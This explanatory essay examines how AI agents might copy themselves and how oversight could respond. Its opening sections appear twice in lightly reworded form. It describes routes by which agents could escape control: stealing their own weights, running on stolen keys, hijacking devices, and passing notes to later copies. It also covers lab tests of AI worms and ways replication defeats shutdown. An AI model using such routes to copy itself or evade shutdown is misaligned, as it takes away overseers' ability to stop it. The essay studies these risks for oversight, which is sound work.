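# Oversight of AI-designed and autonomous systems that can replicate themselves

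## What is a self-replicating system, and why might copying need its own rules?

A self-replicating system, or replicator, brings about working copies of itself that can do the same. Bacteria are the familiar case. People have also made replicators: computer worms, small robots that assemble their own doubles, clumps of frog cells that gather loose cells into new clumps and, most recently, AI systems that install themselves on other computers in laboratory tests. The history chapter *Self-Reproducing Machines* traces the idea of machines that reproduce to the late 1600s, when opponents of Descartes's view that animals are machines thought it absurd that a machine could reproduce. The first simple working versions, in hardware and in software, date from the 1950s.

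Governments, funders and professions already oversee some things that replicate. They have rules for laboratories that grow microbes and for research that could be misused, and computer security specialists have their own practices for handling software that spreads. Most of these rules are older than today's AI, and whether they suit it depends first on what kind of replicator an AI system is.

### What counts as a replicator

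The biologist Richard Dawkins, who brought the word into evolutionary theory, defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators the properties of longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. His definition is too broad for oversight, because it includes a sheet of paper on a photocopier, which cannot copy itself. It is more useful to ask what passes to the copy, what the copy needs from its surroundings, and whether the copy can make further copies.

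Replication depends on a system's surroundings more than the word "self" suggests. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does not copy itself, because genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) measures replication by comparing the future of a place that contains the system with the future of the same place without it, and counting how many more such systems appear. By this measure, replication is a matter of degree and depends on both the system and the place. In the paper's example, snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, argue that a replicator is not properly defined until someone has specified the environment in which it works and the selection it faces there.

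Zachar and Szathmáry treat parent and offspring as equivalent if selection cannot sort them better than chance, so two programs with different code can be the same replicator. Replication can also be indirect. *A Universal Framework* describes a hypothetical robot that can build only robots of a second type, which turn into a third type and then into the first. A rule against "directly copying oneself" would miss this case because no robot in the chain builds its own kind, even though the number of robots of the first type increases.

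Xenobots are clumps of frog cells that swim about and push loose cells into piles, some of which become new swimming clumps. This is called kinematic self-replication, which means copying by moving and assembling loose parts found nearby instead of by growing and dividing. A xenobot carries no separate instructions for this. Its shape determines how it moves and whether it contributes to a new pile, or as Josh Bongard, one of the makers, put it, "the shape is the tape". Researchers supply the dish of loose frog cells it needs, and whether the copies copy again also depends on them. Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023), in *Biological Robots*, call the process fragile and say that the investigator has to adjust several inputs carefully for it to happen at all.

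The modular robot in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in *Nature*, depends even more plainly on its makers. It is a stack of fist-sized cubes, each with a motor, electromagnets and a microprocessor, and it bends over to pick up more cubes and stack them into a second robot. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a stack four cubes high did this in two and a half minutes, using electricity from plates in the floor and new cubes supplied at "feeding" stations. Peter Weiss reported in *Science News* that the cubes' microprocessors already held the sequence of movements. The robot reproduces an arrangement of cubes, while the program and the hard-to-make parts come from outside. A finished copy could in principle repeat the job as long as somebody kept restocking the stations.

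A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help, copying its own code exactly. It needs a network and machines with a weakness it can use, and each copy can start on the next machine as soon as it runs. *A Universal Framework* compares a program that uses the computer's own copying routines to a biological virus, which also carries instructions but no machinery to follow them. The comparison answers the objection that such a program does hardly any of the work itself. How the work is divided matters little to people who have to clean up after a worm.

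The AI case is less settled, because people disagree about what the "itself" is.

### Copying the weights or copying the instructions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A copy of an agent can receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and must be present wherever it runs. It can also receive the instructions and memory that give that particular agent its character. These are the text that sets out its aims and manner, notes on what it has done, and a list of its planned actions.

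A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte. The text files that define an agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running such agents, total about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of that. Copying a terabyte out of a company's data centre is slow and fairly conspicuous, and whoever receives it needs expensive chips to run the model. The agent's files transfer almost instantly, and the copy can run on a cheap rented server that sends its queries to a model hosted elsewhere.

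*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of its weights, its application code and the software needed to run them onto other machines without human supervision. An agent that copied only its text files and ran on somebody else's model would fall outside this definition. It could still be a replicator by Zachar and Szathmáry's test, since the copy might do everything the original did, including make the next copy. To cover both cases, self-copying AI is best defined as an AI system that can set up a running copy of itself on another machine without human help.

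The choice matters because the two kinds of copy have different weak points. An agent that is copied as text depends on the company hosting its model, which can close the account. It depends less on that company if it can switch to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists the routes by which agents could multiply: running on stolen access keys, installing an open-weight model on hijacked computers, or stealing their own weights. Security around a company's weights hinders only the last of these.

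Crawley and Tanaka also rightly count a new member of a population only when there is an additional active system that can help to add more. Copying weights, acquiring a computer or restarting a program is not enough by itself, so a model file on a disk does not yet count as a copy. A controller and its subagents count as one system if they act as one. An AI company that starts thousands of instances for its customers is not replicating its model in this sense either, because the company decides on each instance and can stop it.

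### Why copying changes the risk

The harm from most hazardous things, such as spilled solvent, depends on how much is released. But a replicator that doubles each round grows from one copy to 1,024 in ten rounds and to more than a million in twenty, so the amount released is a poor guide to how much there will eventually be.

Copying also makes an agent harder to shut down. The owner of an ordinary program can switch it off, but once an agent has left its original machines and begun to copy itself, there is "no single off switch" (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can believe it has retired an agent while copies keep running. The copies are still traceable to the organisation, but no one is in charge of them and no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. Even when an agent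 has not copied itself, emergency switches and rollbacks may fail if it has already done something irreversible, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. With copying, a clean-up that removes 99 of 100 copies can still fail, because the remaining one can replicate again.

Copying can also lead to evolution. If copies differ in ways that affect how well they spread, the better spreaders become more common without anyone intending it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from the open environment. They worry about a shift from the first to the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control on reproduction will select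 most strongly for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This does not require high intelligence; the rabies virus has none and still manipulates mammals. A model's weights are normally copied exactly, but an agent's instructions and memory change in everyday use, which gives selection more variation to act on.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that this alarm is premature. He considers today's AI systems domesticated because people have always controlled their reproduction. Deceiving people does not help a chatbot propagate, he argues, so it lacks the self-interest that natural selection gave to animals and viruses. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that people will, at least at first, decide which AI lineages get computing power. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry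 (2026) answer that human breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic faults. They add that with stakes this high, regulators should not wait for certainty. Boudry distrusts that precautionary argument, which he says has done real damage when people used it against nuclear energy and genetically modified crops.

Boudry and his opponents disagree mostly about how near the danger is. They hardly disagree about releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, the act that would end domestication, and Boudry endorses his opponents' proposal to ban it. That makes the ability to copy a reasonable thing to regulate in its own right, apart from how capable or well-behaved a model is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk reviews to go further and assess whether the whole system around a model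 has acquired the means to evolve, with measurable thresholds for when controls should start.

All this assumes that the copies survive, and replicators usually don't survive outside their home conditions. Xenobots live only in very particular environments and biodegrade quickly. The cube robot stops when the cubes run out. Zachar and Szathmáry make the general point that a replicator must multiply faster than it falls apart to count as multiplying. AI agents can also fail by exhausting their budgets, losing access to machines, or getting caught. But the xenobots' limits are only partly reassuring about AI agents, because rentable servers are more common than dishes of dissociated frog embryo cells.

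### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of working copies each copy makes before it stops or someone removes it. The population of copies shrinks if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, until it runs short of places to spread. Epidemiologists use the number to study disease, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that computer scientists have long applied it to malicious software.

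In an invented example, each copy of a program makes two attempts to install another before a defender removes it, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The reproduction number is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A hundred copies lead to 60, then 36, then about 22, and the whole outbreak comes to about 250 copies, including the original hundred. If each copy goes unnoticed for long enough to make four attempts, with the same chance of success, the reproduction number rises to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A hundred copies then lead to 120, then 144, and about 620 in the tenth round.

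Defenders can therefore reduce how long a copy lasts, how often it tries to replicate, or how often it succeeds. They can bring the reproduction number below 1 without stopping every copy. If the number is 1.2, they must prevent a little over one in six of the installations that would otherwise succeed, and if it is 3, more than two in three.

The figure has limits. It doesn't measure time, so 1.2 could mean a doubling in four minutes or in four months, depending on how long a round takes. It is an average, and chance dominates when there are few copies. If the four attempts are independent, a line that starts from a single copy at 1.2 still dies out about 60% of the time. The average can also hide a variant that copies more successfully than the rest, which is the evolutionary worry raised earlier. A population at 0.6 may contain one variant at 1.2, and that variant remains after the others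 have died out.

Crawley and Tanaka add a complication that applies only to systems that can work together. In their model, each attempt to add agents succeeds with probability *q* and a success adds κ new agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in the time an attempt takes. An agent then lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is κ*q*/μ, and the population grows when *q* is greater than μ/κ. Population size doesn't affect whether it grows unless agents pool their discoveries. If they do, the chance of success rises with their number, so a group below a threshold size shrinks while a larger group of the same agents grows. In the invented case above, cooperation that raised the success rate from 30% to 60% would raise the two-attempt program's reproduction number from 0.6 to 1.2. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect and see it in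 animals that do badly in small groups.

This is a toy model, as its makers say. It assumes that available computers never become scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. I expect the second assumption to fail first in practice.

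## What is a self-replicating system, and why might copying need its own rules?

A self-replicating system, or replicator, is a system that brings about working copies of itself that can do the same. Bacteria are a familiar example. People have also made replicators: computer worms, small robots that assemble copies of themselves, clumps of frog cells that gather loose cells into new clumps and, most recently, AI systems that install themselves on other computers in laboratory tests. The history chapter *Self-Reproducing Machines* traces the idea of machine reproduction to the late 1600s, when opponents of Descartes, who held that animals are machines, thought it absurd that a machine could reproduce. The first simple working versions, in hardware and in software, date from the 1950s.

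Governments, funders and professions already oversee some things that multiply. They have rules for laboratories that grow microbes and for research that could be used to cause harm, and computer security specialists have their own practices for dealing with software that spreads. Most of those rules are older than today's AI, and whether they suit it depends first on what kind of replicator an AI system is.

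### What counts as a replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins, who brought the word "replicator" into evolutionary theory, defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He gave replicators the properties of longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recounts. His definition is too broad for oversight because it includes a photocopied sheet of paper, which cannot copy itself. More useful questions are what passes to the copy, what the copy needs from its surroundings, and whether it can make further copies.

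Self-replication depends on the surroundings more than the word "self" suggests. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does not copy itself, because genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) measures replication by comparing the future of a place that contains the system with the future of the same place without it, and seeing how many more such systems turn up. By this measure, replication is a matter of degree and a property of the system and the place together. In the paper's example, snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, hold that a replicator cannot be validly defined without specifying the environment in which it works and the selection it faces there.

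Zachar and Szathmáry treat parent and offspring as equivalent if selection cannot sort them better than chance, so two programs with different code can be the same replicator. Replication can also be indirect. *A Universal Framework* describes a hypothetical robot that can build only robots of a second type. It converts one of these into a third type, which then converts another second-type robot into the original type. The number of originals rises although no robot builds its own kind, so a rule against "directly copying oneself" would not cover this case.

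Xenobots are clumps of frog cells that swim about and push loose cells into piles, some of which become new swimming clumps. This is called kinematic self-replication, which means copying by moving and assembling loose parts found nearby instead of by growing and dividing. A xenobot carries no separate instructions for this. Its shape determines how it moves and whether it contributes to a new pile, or as Josh Bongard, one of the makers, puts it, "the shape is the tape". Researchers have to supply the dish of loose frog cells, and whether the copies copy again also depends on them. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) call the process fragile and say that the investigator has to adjust several inputs carefully for it to happen at all.

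*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in *Nature*, describes a modular robot that depends even more plainly on its makers. The robot is a stack of fist-sized cubes, each with a motor, electromagnets and a microprocessor, and it bends over to pick up more cubes and stack them into a second robot. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a stack four cubes high did this in two and a half minutes, drawing electricity from plates in the floor and taking fresh cubes from "feeding" stations. Peter Weiss reported in *Science News* that the sequence of movements was already stored in the cubes' microprocessors. The robot reproduces only the arrangement of its cubes, while people supply the program and the hard-to-make parts. A finished copy could in principle repeat the process as long as someone kept restocking the stations.

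A worm is a program that copies its own code from computer to computer without human help. It needs a network and machines with a weakness it can use, and each copy can start spreading to the next machine as soon as it runs. *A Universal Framework* compares programs that call on the computer's own copying routines to biological viruses, which also carry instructions but no machinery to follow them. The comparison responds to the objection that such programs do hardly any of the work themselves, though how much they do matters little to people who have to clean up after a worm.

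The AI case is less settled, because it is not obvious what the "itself" is.

### Copying the weights or copying the instructions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Two different things can pass to an agent's copy. The first is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and must be present wherever it runs. The second is the instructions and memory that give a particular agent its character, including text that sets out its aims and manner, notes on what it has done, and a list of remaining tasks.

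The files that define an AI agent are much smaller than the model it uses. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, the text files that define an agent total about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of that. Moving a terabyte out of a company's data centre is slow and fairly conspicuous, and whoever receives it needs expensive chips to run the model. The agent's files can be copied in a moment, and the copy can run on a cheap rented server that sends its queries to a model hosted elsewhere.

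*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of its weights, its application code and the software needed to run them onto other machines without human supervision. An agent that copied only its text files, and ran on somebody else's model, would fall outside this definition. It could still be a replicator by Zachar and Szathmáry's test, since the copy might do everything the original did, including make the next copy. The term self-copying AI should cover both cases, so it should mean an AI system that can set up a running copy of itself on another machine without human help.

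The choice matters because the two kinds of copy have different weak points. An agent that is copied as text depends on the company hosting the model, which can close the account. It depends less on that company if it can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists ways agents could multiply: running on stolen access keys, installing an open-weight model on hijacked computers, or stealing their own weights. Securing a company's weights hinders only the last of these.

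Crawley and Tanaka are also right to count strictly. Copying weights, acquiring a computer or restarting a program adds a member to a population only if it results in another active system that can help to add more, so a model file on a disk doesn't count. A controller and the subagents working under it count as one member if they act as one. A model also isn't replicating itself when its maker starts thousands of instances for customers, because the company decides on each one and can stop it.

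### Why copying changes the risk

The harm from most hazardous things, such as spilled solvent, depends on how much gets out. But one replicator that doubles every round becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, so the amount released is a poor guide to how much people will eventually have to deal with.

Copying also makes an agent harder to shut down. The owner of an ordinary program can switch it off, but once an agent has left the machines it started on and begun to copy itself, there is "no single off switch", as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that believes it has retired an agent while copies keep running. The copies can still be traced to the organisation, but no one oversees them and no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. Legal scholars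 have doubts even about agents that stay where they were deployed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail, especially if an agent has already done something irreversible. With agents that copy themselves, a clean-up can remove ninety-nine copies in a hundred and still fail, because the remaining copy can replicate again.

Copies can also evolve. If they differ in ways that affect how well they spread, the better spreaders become more common without anyone having intended it. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from the open environment. Any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to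 *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper. Evolution can produce manipulation without intelligence, as it did in the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals. Copied weights normally match the original exactly, but an agent's instructions and memory change in everyday use, which gives selection more variation to act on.

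The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the alarm is premature. He considers today's AI systems domesticated because people have always controlled their reproduction. He argues that deceiving people does not help a chatbot propagate, so it lacks the kind of interest that natural selection gave to animals and viruses. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects that people will, at least at first, decide which AI lineages get computing power. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that human breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic faults. They add that the stakes are so high that regulators should not wait for certainty. Boudry distrusts this precautionary argument, which he says did real damage when used against nuclear energy and genetically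 modified crops.

Boudry and his opponents disagree mostly about how near the danger is. He endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so there is hardly any dispute about the act that would end domestication. It is therefore reasonable to regulate the ability to copy in its own right, apart from how capable or well-behaved a model is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk reviews to go further and assess whether the whole system around a model has acquired the means to evolve, with measurable thresholds for when controls should start.

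All this assumes that the copies survive, but replicators usually don't survive outside their home conditions. Xenobots live only in very particular environments and biodegrade quickly. The cube robot stops when the cubes run out. Zachar and Szathmáry argue more generally that a replicator must multiply faster than it falls apart, or it is not really multiplying. AI agents can also fail if they exhaust their budgets, lose access to machines, or are noticed by defenders. But the limits on xenobots are only partly reassuring about AI agents, because rentable servers are much more common than dishes of loose frog embryo cells.

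### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of working copies each copy makes before it stops or someone removes it. A population of copies shrinks if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, until there are few places left to spread. The measure comes from epidemiology, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that computer scientists have long used it for malicious software.

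In an invented example, each copy of a program makes two attempts to install another before a defender removes it, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The reproduction number, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A hundred copies lead to 60, those to 36, and those to about 22, and the whole outbreak comes to about 250 copies, including the original hundred. If each copy lasts long enough for four attempts, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and a hundred copies lead to 120, then 144, and after ten rounds about 620. The outbreak now grows because each copy goes unnoticed for longer, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

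Defenders can therefore reduce how long a copy lasts, how often it tries to copy itself, or how often it succeeds. They can bring a reproduction number of 1.2 below 1 without stopping every copy, by preventing slightly more than one in six of the installations that would otherwise succeed. A reproduction number of 3 would require them to prevent more than two in three.

The figure doesn't measure speed, so 1.2 could mean a doubling in four minutes or in four months, depending on how long a round takes. It is also an average, and when there are few copies, the outcome depends mostly on chance. If the four attempts are independent, a line that starts from a single copy at 1.2 still dies out about 60% of the time. The average can also hide differences between variants. A population at 0.6 may contain one variant at 1.2, and that variant may be what is left after the others die out, which is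 the evolutionary worry raised earlier.

Crawley and Tanaka add a complication that applies to systems that can work together. In their model, each agent makes one attempt per round to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ new agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents disappears each round, so an agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average. The reproduction number is therefore κ*q*/μ, and the population grows when *q* is greater than μ/κ, whatever its size. But if agents pool their discoveries, *q* can rise with their number. There is then a threshold size below which a group shrinks and above which it grows, a pattern ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In the invented case above, cooperation that raised the success rate from 30% to 60% would raise the two-attempt program's reproduction number from 0.6 to 1.2.

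Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that this is a toy model. It assumes that the agents never run out of computers to occupy and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, which seems doubtful. Still, it gives a reason not to be much reassured by a safety test on a handful of agents.

### What existing oversight is for

Biosafety aims to keep biological agents from infecting the people who work with them or accidentally escaping the laboratory. Its practitioners assess the organism and the planned procedure together, then match precautions to the hazard using four biosafety levels, which range from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits. They take copying for granted, since a few escaped virus particles matter only because they can multiply. Most of the effort goes into preventing the first escape, and if one happens, public health authorities largely take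 over.

Dual-use review addresses the deliberate misuse of research that could be used for good or harm. A laboratory with faultless containment can still publish a method that lets someone elsewhere do harm. Reviewers therefore ask whether the work should go ahead, in what form, and how much of it to publish. Nobody can recall a paper once people have read it. The problem is worse with software, because the published result may be the working program itself.

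Software security aims to keep computers and data usable and under their owners' control when others try to take them over. It assumes that systems already in use have flaws. Practitioners look for those flaws, distribute patches, limit what an intruder can reach, and restore what the intruder has damaged. Patches lower a worm's reproduction number by reducing the number of machines that can run its next copy, and this doesn't require anyone to find the existing copies.

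The norms in these fields differ in who makes them and whom they bind. A law binds everyone within a jurisdiction, at least on paper. One legal proposal for AI, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would require every copy to be registered the moment an agent makes it and would forbid unregistered copying. Agents copy too fast for a decision on each copy, so the rule has to be in place beforehand. A funding condition binds only those who take the money, so a privately financed laboratory can fall outside it. Professional custom depends on what colleagues will tolerate. The best-known example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for the new techniques of combining DNA. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, observes that those precautions loosened within a decade as competition grew. Company policy binds only the company that writes it.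 *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability requiring safeguards. Either company could change that list without asking anyone.

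## Can current AI systems copy themselves?

Some current AI systems can copy themselves when researchers tell them to and set up a test that makes it feasible. The demonstrations so far have taken place on machines that the researchers controlled and had often deliberately left unsecured.

Tests of self-copying can measure capability, meaning whether a system can copy itself when told to, or propensity, meaning whether it tries to without being asked. If a model's weights are public, anyone can tell it to copy itself, so capability alone makes it a hazard. Propensity matters more to the companies and customers who run agents for ordinary work and would never give such an instruction. The results of either kind of test depend heavily on how much of the job the testers do for the agent in advance.

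### The first demonstrations

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first widely noticed results in December 2024. It built agents on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to copy themselves. The agent using Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's in 90%. In March 2025 the same team reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested had copied themselves. Some of the 11 used models with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

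A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, running copy that worked like the original, on a device the agent could reach. The agents didn't have to break into or pay for anything. The researchers had given them tools for running commands and access to the files they needed to copy. A short script can also copy files and start a program, but somebody has to write it. The agents worked out the steps themselves and dealt with errors on the way, which was a real but modest ability for a model in 2024.

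*SOCK* (2025), which presents a benchmark for self-replication, also criticizes the early experiments for often leaving out persistence, meaning whether a copy keeps running once it exists. It argues that they gave too little weight to practical limits, such as computing power, the money to pay for it, and the amount of text a model can handle at once. It also faults the experimenters for not releasing their tests in a form that others could run on later models. The 90% figure is therefore the chance of finishing the last part of the task from a starting point that a runaway agent would first have to reach, not the chance of escape.

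### Testing the steps separately

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, identifies four abilities that an agent would need to replicate across the internet: getting its own weights, getting money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying on them without people regaining control. The institute's researchers identified these abilities by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to the conditions required for it to happen.

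The benchmark has 20 families of tasks under these headings. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud-computing company, and in another it has to pass an identity check of the kind banks use. The "recursive replication" family comes closest to the definition of a replicator, because the agent has to set up copies of itself across a network and the researchers then test whether a copy can do the same. The researchers ran all the tasks in a sealed environment, with simulated payment firms and cloud providers where possible.

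They tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when it faced the hardest variants. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. This is a generous measure, because outside a test, an agent that sets off an alarm on its first try may not get a second. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time.

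The models did well when they had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to steal model weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. The AI Security Institute expected the identity check to become easier soon because image generators had improved since the tests.

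The institute concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. The first claim depends on how the agent replicates, as the institute acknowledges by tying it to the method of replication it had in mind. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights, since they are already public, and an agent that hijacks other people's devices doesn't need to buy computing power or pass identity checks. So the failed identity checks are reassuring about agents that would rent servers, but hardly reassuring about agents that would spread from device to device like a computer worm.

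The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. The top models were better at the early stages, getting computing power and money, than at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

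That rise, often shortened to "from 5% to 60%", is in the success rate on simplified versions of separate steps, although the short form makes it sound like the chance of a complete replication. The results are more than a year old, and models have become much stronger since, so they are better evidence of the trend than of what current models can do.

An AI agent that can do each step of copying itself may still fail at the whole task, partly because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that copying takes ten steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all ten in about 35% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Fairly small gains in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so it is not very reassuring when a model can do nearly all the steps but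 not the whole task. Real attempts would be less tidy, since an agent can retry some steps, while a mistake on others might end the attempt.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

The alternative is to test the whole sequence, which researchers had begun to do by 2026. Groups in Toronto and at Palisade Research showed agents spreading across test networks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) then looked at whether small models could do this on household devices. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a team that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

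A model's size determines who can shut it down. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights, and models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor and stop them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts these models with open-weight models of a few billion weights, which no company controls. If such a model could spread by itself across badly secured devices, there would be no data centre where it could be shut down.

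The research has several parts, and they support the warning to different degrees.

One part tested whether a small model, with 9 billion weights, could get an AI model running on hardware it had not prepared for. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware works on the devices its author had in mind, but Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm containing a model could work out for itself how to run on an unfamiliar device. The hardware result is probably the most solid of the results, and it concerns installation, one of the steps models did poorly on in the AI Security Institute's tests.

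Another part tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, so they split it across all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that speed, a page of 500 words takes around half an hour. A person would find that unbearably slow, but a worm could still use the model, although the slow speed would give defenders more time.

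The copying took place on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The researchers infected one machine with an AI worm, a worm that uses an AI model to decide how to spread. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to each and set up a working AI model there. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence, which is broadly consistent with the arithmetic above.

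The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports two limits that the researchers stated. The imitation devices required no login, so the researchers regard the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there.

The second limit is more important. The warning is about a replicator that nobody can shut down because it has no centre, but the worm in the experiment relied on a central server, and switching that server off would have stopped it. The model with the skill to spread was too big for the devices, and the models closer to the right size lacked the skill. The researchers acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

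They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one should match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They call the timing a rough estimate. With a few weeks of the year left, it is too early to call the forecast wrong. To confirm it, someone would need to show a small model completing the cycle on the same simplified network, which is a lower bar than some of the coverage implied. The standfirst of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reads "self-spreading AI could arrive this year", but the forecast for this year covers only the test result, and any spreading would come later.

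Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the inherited notes. All else being equal, that increase would raise a reproduction number of 0.6 to about 1.1, so a population that would have died out would grow instead. A test that stops at the first copy may therefore understate what later copies can do.

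### How far the results carry outside the laboratory

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". Nolan reports that Kurtzer concluded the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and still had not shown what they claimed in their headline. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar objections.

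Kurtzer has a good case on self-replication. Eight devices that take direction from one server look more like one system with eight parts than like eight replicators. Kurtzer's objection to the explicit orders is weaker. The orders rule out any conclusion about propensity, but a test of capability has to begin with some kind of instruction.

The missing login is harder to weigh. The experiment did not test whether a small model could break into a device with a working login, but many real devices have almost no such protection. Stanciuc mentions Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, without the kind of AI worm that Anthropic describes. That supports the judgement in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) that the threat is "less novel than it seems", though the scale of Kimwolf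 shows that the old weakness is still serious.

Company networks usually have somebody paid to defend them. The website Live in the Future notes that, in the Palisade experiment, each target had chips capable of running the model and ran a vulnerable web application that a competent administrator would have patched. A rogue agent would have to find such machines for itself. The success rate on undefended targets can't be assumed to hold for defended ones, and the tests described here don't offer a good way to estimate one from the other.

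Stanciuc reports the researchers' estimate that even a network of hijacked TV boxes as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100s. These are high-end AI chips, and 40 of them fit in five standard servers. Such a network would therefore be a poor place to run anything like a leading model. It could still be a nuisance or worse, since people use botnets to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, which doesn't require a capable model.

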